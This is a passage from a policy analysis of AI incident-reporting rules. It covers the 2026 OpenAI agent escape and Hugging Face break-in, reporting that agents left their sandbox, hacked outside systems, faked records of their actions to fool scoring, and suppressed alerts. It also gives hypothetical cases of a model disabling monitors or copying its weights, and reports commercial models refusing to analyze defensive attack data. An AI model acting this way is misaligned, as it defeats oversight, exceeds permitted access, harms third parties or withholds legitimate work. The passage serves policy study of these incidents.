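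The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The first report covers the basic facts and the developer's response. An analysis of the cause can wait for the final report, due within 60 days after the incident is over, with updates at least every four weeks until then. This largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the Commission's form for these reports.

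The code also requires signatories to report on their models even if no harm has occurred. By the time a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must update the report if something materially undermines its explanation, which a near miss or a change in the model's capabilities can do.

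### Developer A under the three laws

The reporting requirements depend heavily on where the danger appears, as A's actual finding and four variations on it show. The EU column assumes that A has signed the code.

| What happens | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model breaks into a copy of a network during a test | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report, but the result goes into the Model Report by release |
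| During ordinary internal use, the model disables a monitor to hide its actions | 15 days, if this shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | No incident report unless it leads to one of the listed harms |
| The model copies its weights to an outside server and no one suffers injury | No incident report, unless the deception clause applies | The same | Five days |
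| The model breaks into a real hospital's network and a patient dies | 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | Five days for the breach and ten for the death, or two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
| A model already on sale turns out to have the same ability | No incident report | No incident report | A Model Report update if the finding materially undermines the case for release |

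A's finding could still reach California in a periodic summary, but probably too late. If A had sent its last summary just before the test, the next might not be due for three months, about seven weeks after B's release. A could also leave the finding out if the test had assessed what outsiders might do with the model, since these periodic summaries cover only risks from internal use. Both states also require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but if B releases first, A's published summary would also come too late for B.

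In the EU, the AI Office would get A's test result in the Model Report by the time A released the model there. The office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days to submit the full report if the company sends the main justification first. But if A decides not to release the model because it considers it too dangerous, A has no Model Report to file, so the AI Office could learn less from a cautious developer than from one that releases its model.

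The AI Office could find out sooner through an indirect process that is rather slow and uncertain. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk, and A's staff had not expected a model to be able to break into well-defended networks for another year. The surprise could oblige A to reassess its safety framework and correct the estimate. A would then have to send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. An attentive official might notice that the estimated date was now a year earlier and ask why.

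The last row of the table is the main exception to the rule that developers must report only after harm occurs. If A found that its new training method gave an older, publicly available model the same ability, European rules could require A to tell the AI Office before anyone misused that ability. The code allows a "reasonable" time to finish the update, then up to five business days to submit it. The AI Office could also pass relevant information to B, and if B had signed the code, it would have to consider that information when assessing its own model. The California and New York laws have no comparable provisions.

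### Reporting a weakened claim

Legislators need to define a reportable finding so that developers report dangers before harm occurs but don't have to report every surprising test. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes using the developer's own safety argument to decide what must be reported. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, a lab that studies dangerous behavior in AI models. His proposal, published in March 2025 before California or New York had passed its law, has three phases.

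In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. It might start with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, supported by the narrower claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

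An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer discovers that someone is using the model for guidance on attacking an electricity substation, it must report this whether or not the attack succeeds. The developer would not need to report most other misuse, because it would not weaken any of the claims.

In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, by emergency phone line or a short form. The developer describes what happened, the effects, and what it has done in response. The agency coordinates any containment, for example by bringing in grid operators and other parts of government.

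The plan's final phase, "hardening defenses", aims to prevent a repeat. The agency can investigate with access to the model, some of its internal workings, and the relevant documents. It can then order safety improvements at the developer that reported the incident and at others with the same weakness. A's report could therefore lead to a binding order to B without any agreement between the two.

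Ortega supports the plan by pointing to nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where companies or laboratories already report events that hurt no one. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Operators must notify the US nuclear regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment.

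The nuclear comparison supports reporting near misses, but it helps less with defining them. The nuclear regulator can list the cooling and protection systems whose activation or failure counts as a near miss, because engineers know which parts keep a reactor safe. No one has an equivalent list for AI models. Ortega proposes that each developer write its own list, in the form of claims.

This still has advantages over a more general definition. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, uses the term "serious AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Ortega points out that staff on duty may be unable to judge quickly whether an event could lead to such harms. For example, if they learn that someone plans to use the model to flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic, they may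 have no water expert to ask. Checking the event against a claim the company has already written should be faster.

### An attack on the electricity grid

Ortega illustrates the three phases with an invented attack. A malicious user has a frontier model prepare a spear-phishing campaign (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) against employees of an electricity grid, presumably to bring the grid down. In its national security case, the developer had conceded that the model could help with a cyberattack, but claimed that its safeguards were robust against jailbreaks. The developer finds the misuse, checks the case and sees that the claim no longer holds.

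Six hours after the discovery, the developer calls the agency. It has already blocked the attacker's known internet addresses, and it tells officials what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans. The agency confirms with the grid company that the attack has not happened, helps protect the employees, and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.

On day 20, the agency opens an investigation. It gets the full record of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak that bypassed Llama Guard, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Investigators vary the prompts and work out which parts made the jailbreak succeed. They also find that the developer had never tested the model's spear-phishing ability.

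The agency orders the developer, and any other developer that left this threat out of its national security case, to add it. It also turns the jailbreak into new tests that developers must run before releasing a model. Plausibly, the early phone call would protect the grid, and the shared tests would make the same mistake less common. Ortega's story assumes that similar attacks would be prevented, but an attacker might find a different jailbreak the following week.

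### Does the proposal cover A?

As written, Ortega's plan doesn't cover A's model, because it applies only to models the public can already use and A's is still in testing. He notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. That extension would be important because A needs to report before B's release, and A might not release its own model publicly until much later.

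Even then, the timing of the claim would matter, because developers run tests partly to find out what they can claim. If A's model breaks into the network before A has written its case, A will write a different case, and the result won't weaken any claim. A would need to file its expectations early, perhaps when training began, including a statement such as "we do not expect this model to complete a network intrusion unaided." The test result would contradict that statement and start the 24-hour period. The agency could then hear from A on the first day and have nearly six weeks to get B to run the same test.

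The EU code already contains parts of this. Its Model Report is a written argument for why a model's risks are acceptable. Developers must update the report when something materially undermines that argument, which is close to Ortega's trigger. Their estimates of future abilities resemble the early statement that A would need. A European regulator could get much of the benefit by requiring notice within a day or two when a model reaches one of the estimated ability levels earlier than expected, whether or not the company plans to release it.

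### Too many reports, or too few claims

The Frontier Model Forum's worry about flooding officials with minor notices applies strongly here. If a developer claims that its safeguards are robust against jailbreaks, every successful jailbreak may weaken the claim, and people constantly find new jailbreaks. Ortega leaves it to later research to set a standard of evidence for deciding when a claim is weaker.

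Ortega admits that developers could avoid many reports by making fewer claims. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But the broader the claim, the harder it is to tell whether an event weakens it. Staff would then have to make the kind of judgment Ortega wanted to spare them when he rejected the OECD's definition.

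Anthropic's dispute with the government in June shows how a developer's duty to report could depend on the wording of its national security case. Suppose the case for Fable 5 had claimed that no one could get past the safeguards on cyberattacks. Amazon's jailbreak would have weakened that claim, and Anthropic would have had a day to report it. If the case had claimed only that Fable gave attackers no more help than other available models did, Anthropic could have replied that weaker models found the same software flaws, and it might have had nothing to report. If the two sides had agreed on the case, both would at least have known in advance which question mattered.

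The EU's word "materially" is a sensible filter, and the code lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report. To be workable, Ortega's plan probably needs both, along with broad claims and a few specific ones that the agency chooses. Reports about the specific claims could be automatic, while the broad claims would cover dangers that no one had listed. Companies would still file some unnecessary reports, but an official can close one in minutes, while a missing report about a model like A's could leave B without a warning.

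### Leaks and staff

A full set of national security cases would be a valuable target for spies because it would describe what the strongest models can do and which safeguards restrict them. The incident reports would add working ways around those safeguards. Ortega says little about keeping this information secret. The California Legislature was more careful with its internal-use summaries, limiting access to staff with a specific need to know. But exempting a report from public records requests does not protect it from hackers, and each official who receives a forwarded copy adds some risk.

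The first notice can leave out most of the dangerous detail. A could tell an agency that its model broke into a simulated network of a certain kind and that B might soon face the same problem, without describing the training method or the attack. Investigators could examine the rest on A's computers. Ortega mentions that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. A similar arrangement for AI developers would leave fewer copies of sensitive files in government offices.

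Besides the risk of leaks, a developer could face investigations or lawsuits over what it reports, since neither state law shields it from them. California can also send a report to the same federal government that forced Fable off the market. The EU code does recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If early reports were better protected, A's lawyers would have less reason to read "critical safety incident" as narrowly as they can.

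The agency would also need people who can take an emergency call at night, judge an unfamiliar test result, and later investigate a model from the inside. Ortega leaves open whether the government could find them. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They warned that the office's existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. They also recommended that the Commission make its recruitment more like that of UK AISI, which hires quickly and pays well above normal government salaries.

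New York will charge large developers the cost of running its new office, which should help with funding but won't supply experts by January. For now, California sends reports to an emergency management agency and New York sends them to a financial regulator, while CAISI has the testers but no legal right to be told about a finding. California can forward a report to CAISI, and that could take hours instead of weeks if the two offices agreed beforehand on whom to call.

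## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and who was told

A break-in tested the reporting rules in July 2026. OpenAI was running a security evaluation on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got out and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

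Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks, but didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Eight weeks of signs

The main source for the weeks before the attack is the technical report OpenAI published afterwards. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

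On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down and rebuilt it. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The security tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

One outside company, JFrog, was warned about a flaw in its product before the attack on Hugging Face. The software industry has a well-established custom of reporting such flaws privately to the maker, who then writes a patch. No such custom existed for reporting that a developer's agents were behaving like attackers. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

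A warning in May could also have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create files on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and it is unclear whether its staff noticed at the time.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already investigated two alerts and let the testing continue, so a third would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

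### From the attack to the public statements

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The table starts with the earlier notice to JFrog, then lists who learned what in the weeks after the break-in.

| Date | Who learned | From whom | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog | OpenAI | Its software had a flaw |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement | Hugging Face | AI agents of unknown origin had broken in |
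| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face | The same |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public, including other developers | OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| By 23 July | Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser | Unclear | OpenAI's model had gone rogue |
| Late July | Owners of other affected services | OpenAI | Agents had used accounts on their services |
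| 26 August | The public | OpenAI and METR | Detailed accounts of the incident |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have suspected then that the intruder was OpenAI's own model.

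On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its internal systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found an address belonging to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later. The long delay came earlier, while its staff had evidence they did not understand. A stricter legal deadline would probably not have shortened that delay. New York's 72-hour reporting period, for example, would probably have started on 20 July at the earliest.

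A simple way for victims to ask developers whether an attacking AI system is theirs might have helped more. By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and knew that the attacker was an AI system. If it had sent a few identifying details to each major developer, OpenAI might have matched them to its own system some days sooner. Hugging Face already had another reason to talk to developers, because the commercial models it first tried for its investigation refused to analyze the attack data. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

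OpenAI's quick announcement is only weak evidence that developers will report their own incidents. Hugging Face had already published its account, told law enforcement and found a trace leading to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky and perhaps pointless. A developer can keep quiet much more easily when no one else knows about the incident. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

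### What governments heard

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI. This fits the dates the companies gave, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July.

It is harder to establish when OpenAI itself told the government. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no names or dates. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes a White House official on 23 July but does not identify who briefed Kratsios. The part of OpenAI's technical report about the initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside advisers, but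 none with a government agency.

Congress also had trouble finding out who was told. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. Representative Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had named no agencies when asked whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any other agency. OpenAI may well have told several agencies and declined to list them, but outsiders can't tell whether CAISI heard anything before the public did.

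There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed an incident report with California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. No one had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. Snow's testimony doesn't rule out a voluntary report.

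The law's clause on deceptive models might still have applied, because it exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking. Sixteen days after Snow testified, METR reported that agents had researched how to fake the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes. OpenAI could answer that the fakes were all small and were meant to fool the test's scoring system, not the company's security staff. KQED reads the exemption more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

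If the EU code covered these models, its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have made a report due around 25 July.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. OpenAI now wants a tougher law as well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

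### What other developers could learn

None of these accounts describes a private warning from OpenAI to its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that on 24 July AI executives were publicly asking for more information. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement may have prompted them to search their own records, or to publish something they already knew.

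Another developer would mainly have wanted to know whether its own tests could go wrong the same way. OpenAI's July statement named the evaluation and outlined the escape, which was enough for a competitor to start checking its isolation controls. The August report gave more of the causes: OpenAI had unintentionally given agents some impossible tasks, the models had learned to persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents had drawn them away from their assignments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior.

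Rivals waited five weeks for the fuller explanation. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the investigation was complicated and the early conclusions changed. But OpenAI could have sent other developers a short preliminary note, such as "check your security tests for impossible tasks." The antitrust risk would have been low, because the note would not have included prices or release plans.

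### The second escape, in September

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training the internal model that had led the attack and models derived from it. Under stricter internal deadlines, its new monitoring is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its plan, OpenAI promises to settle who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for sending them.

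On 20 September, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. The automatic shutdown also failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the escape was detected after 15 minutes and that the model then ran for another two and a half hours. Forkast is a less established outlet, so these figures deserve some caution.

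If the 15-minute figure is right, OpenAI noticed the September escape far faster than the July one, when 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that started the main response. The public also heard sooner after the escape, within 6 days in September compared with 13 in July. But once OpenAI had noticed, it took longer to tell the public, about 5 days in September compared with 2 in July. The extra days may have done little harm if the model damaged nothing outside the company.

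OpenAI announced a second pause in training on about 25 September. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had warned the agencies involved, but gave no date for the warnings. The warnings concerned the summer incidents, so they are not evidence that OpenAI quickly told the government about the September escape.

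In one case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The commission said no nonpublic information was accessed. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected.

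### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico story. The summary does not say who first told the office. Other states also wanted answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

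On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the main claims are that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, endangering the public and creating a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI also lacked adequate monitoring, and Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices.

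OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

Boone describes no claim that OpenAI failed to file an incident report, but the suit uses the company's disclosures against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. But they would also have to consider Bonta's complaint that no one knows the full extent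 of the problem because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI might have faced a stronger deception claim if it had kept those findings secret and investigators had obtained them later.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can also give warnings, because they can see what happens inside a developer without relying on its public statements. Soon after the July disclosure, METR called for companies to log cases of agent misbehavior and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

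OpenAI allowed a version of this, letting two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they acknowledge were often unreliable. OpenAI's July statement had described the agents as seeking solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

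METR's investigation could not settle whether OpenAI should have warned Hugging Face earlier. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response, so the dates on which staff noticed things still come mainly from the company. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, though METR said the removed information was not important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of its judgments during drafting and redaction.

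Two longer-term arrangements followed. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November.

| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR and Redwood Research | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
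| Access | Six days on site, for a set period of events | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Right to publish | Yes, after OpenAI's review | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| Company's powers | Could remove nonpublic information | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiners or end the arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

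Even narrow redactions can remove much of the most useful evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

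The conclusion is still useful as a warning, since a government or a rival can prepare for faster progress without knowing how Anthropic achieved it. But a skeptical official can't check the estimate and has to trust METR. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the problem METR was warning about. Developers could let evaluators show CAISI the full evidence and publish only what is safe to release, much as Kolt and colleagues proposed for developers' own reports. Anthropic might not welcome that, however, after the Commerce Department's treatment of Fable.

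Publication is also slow. METR's report on Hugging Face appeared four weeks after its researchers first arrived at OpenAI. To prevent harm, an embedded evaluator would need permission to call a government agency or a threatened company directly and give a short description before the developer had time to negotiate over it. After the alert of 5 July, an evaluator at OpenAI would have had about six days to get someone to stop the tests before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

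## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings among developers

When OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, the company already had a confidential way to warn other developers. In March 2025 it had signed an agreement with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) to share safety information about frontier models. If developers A and B were both members, the agreement would be the obvious way for A to warn B.

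### What members can share

Preparing the agreement took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in models such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
- threats, meaning people or methods that could give someone unauthorized access to a model or control over it
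- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously

A's discovery clearly belongs in the last category. But the agreement is voluntary, so A could also keep the result to itself.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards, improving monitoring and preparing for incidents. B could turn A's warning into a test for its own model and train the model to refuse that sort of task, but it could not use a description of A's training method to build a stronger model. The list does not mention release dates, though B could still decide on its own to delay a release if its tests went badly.

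The limits on use are hard to enforce. An engineer who learns that a training method produced a big jump in ability can't forget it, and the Forum's public descriptions mention no audits or penalties. Developer A therefore has good reason to leave its method out of the warning, even if developer B has promised to respect the limits.

The agreement is also a contract, and companies can't exempt themselves from antitrust law by signing one, so members still couldn't safely use the channel to agree on release dates.

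### How a warning travels

The Forum has published little about how the sharing works. It says it built legal and technical systems for exchanging information securely while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It also says it brings together the teams that work directly on a given risk, so one developer's warning would presumably reach another's security researchers.

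Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler way of sharing warnings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other member companies. The decision to share A's result is harder because, unlike those jailbreaks and reports, it is secret.

Several details that would matter to A remain unclear. The Forum doesn't say whether a warning goes to all the other members or only to those the sender chooses, whether the sender can stay anonymous, how soon someone must read the warning, or which executives may see it. The last detail matters because B's researchers can run A's test but probably can't hold back a release. The executive who can hold it back most needs the warning, but is also the person A's lawyers would least like A to talk to.

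The contents stay among the members. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so A would have to call CAISI separately.

### The published record

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, said in July 2025 that the details of how members had implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, gives a little more detail. It says members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

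That is reasonable evidence that members use the channel for jailbreaks, but weak evidence about warnings like A's, because none of the examples is a newly discovered ability. The Forum also gives no numbers. It has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could safely publish how many warnings members sent in each category and how long recipients took to respond.

The best-documented warning from one member to another is Amazon's report to Anthropic in June 2026 about the Fable jailbreak. Public accounts don't mention the Forum. The Forum's limits restrict what recipients do with information, and Amazon had made the discovery itself, so they probably wouldn't have stopped Amazon from telling the White House as well.

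### Who is outside

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startup or smaller company. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, is not a member either. The Forum also has no Chinese members, which leaves out the makers of the strongest open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, helped found a working group with Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and others that sets security and data-sharing norms for AI agents.

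In February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. Wider sharing is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. But each new participant could leak a warning, and members may share less with a company they don't know well.

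Smaller companies would probably benefit most but find it hardest to take part. The Just Security article points out that they have fewer resources for legal reviews, which also distract them from their main work.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

Forum members' response to distillation shows how far they have been willing to cooperate. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. It is often harmless. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described it as a common way to create synthetic training data.

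Developers object when a competitor distills their models on a large scale and hides its identity. The copy can gain much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and the competitor may then release it as an open-weight model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information in 2026 that pointed to large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

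A single company may see only part of a campaign. Suppose a developer wants three million answers and opens 1,000 accounts at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has to send only 1,000 questions from each account, which might be normal for a busy programmer, so none of the three companies sees anything unusual. If they compared records, they might find the same questions arriving at all three from the same networks.

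Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has identified information that companies could usefully compare, including details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, their patterns of behavior, and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the prompt. But a distiller could avoid a match by changing a word or two in each prompt, so the companies would still need to compare accounts and behavior.

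Some of this exchange has begun. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the limits of this work to a House subcommittee on 4 June. The transcript is in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Meserole said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, the Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation at all.

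The two accounts are compatible if the companies compared signs of distillation but never discussed a joint response. The Just Security article goes further and says that US companies are not working together to stop distillation. That may be true of a joint response, but it leaves out the detection work that Bloomberg described.

Meserole also said that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six. He suspected distillation was part of the reason. That is plausible, but he gave no estimate of how much it contributed, and Chinese developers have also become better at building models themselves.

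### How risky would a joint response be?

The antitrust risk of "countering" distillation depends heavily on what the companies do. If Anthropic tells Google that certain accounts look suspicious, and Google investigates and closes them, the risk is fairly low because Google has made its own decision. If the companies agree that a customer banned by one will lose access to all of them, they are jointly refusing to do business with someone, which is legally riskier. A mistake would also harm the customer more, since they could lose access to every leading American model at once.

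A stronger measure would be to offer new models only to trusted partners for the first few months. All the leading developers would need to do this, because a distiller shut out by one company could copy a competitor's equally good model instead. The Just Security article acknowledges that such a plan could resemble an agreement to limit output, and so might be illegal under the per se rule.

Meserole didn't say which of these responses worried the members' lawyers. They would have had good reason to worry about the last one, but it is harder to see why antitrust law should stop engineers from discussing how to recognize and close fraudulent accounts, as long as each company makes its own decisions.

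### Antitrust fears and other explanations

Meserole's testimony is the best public evidence that antitrust fears have deterred members from working together, because he runs the organization and described, under oath, a specific conversation that had not happened. The Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would not allow much contact between ordinary employees without official guidance or legal protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

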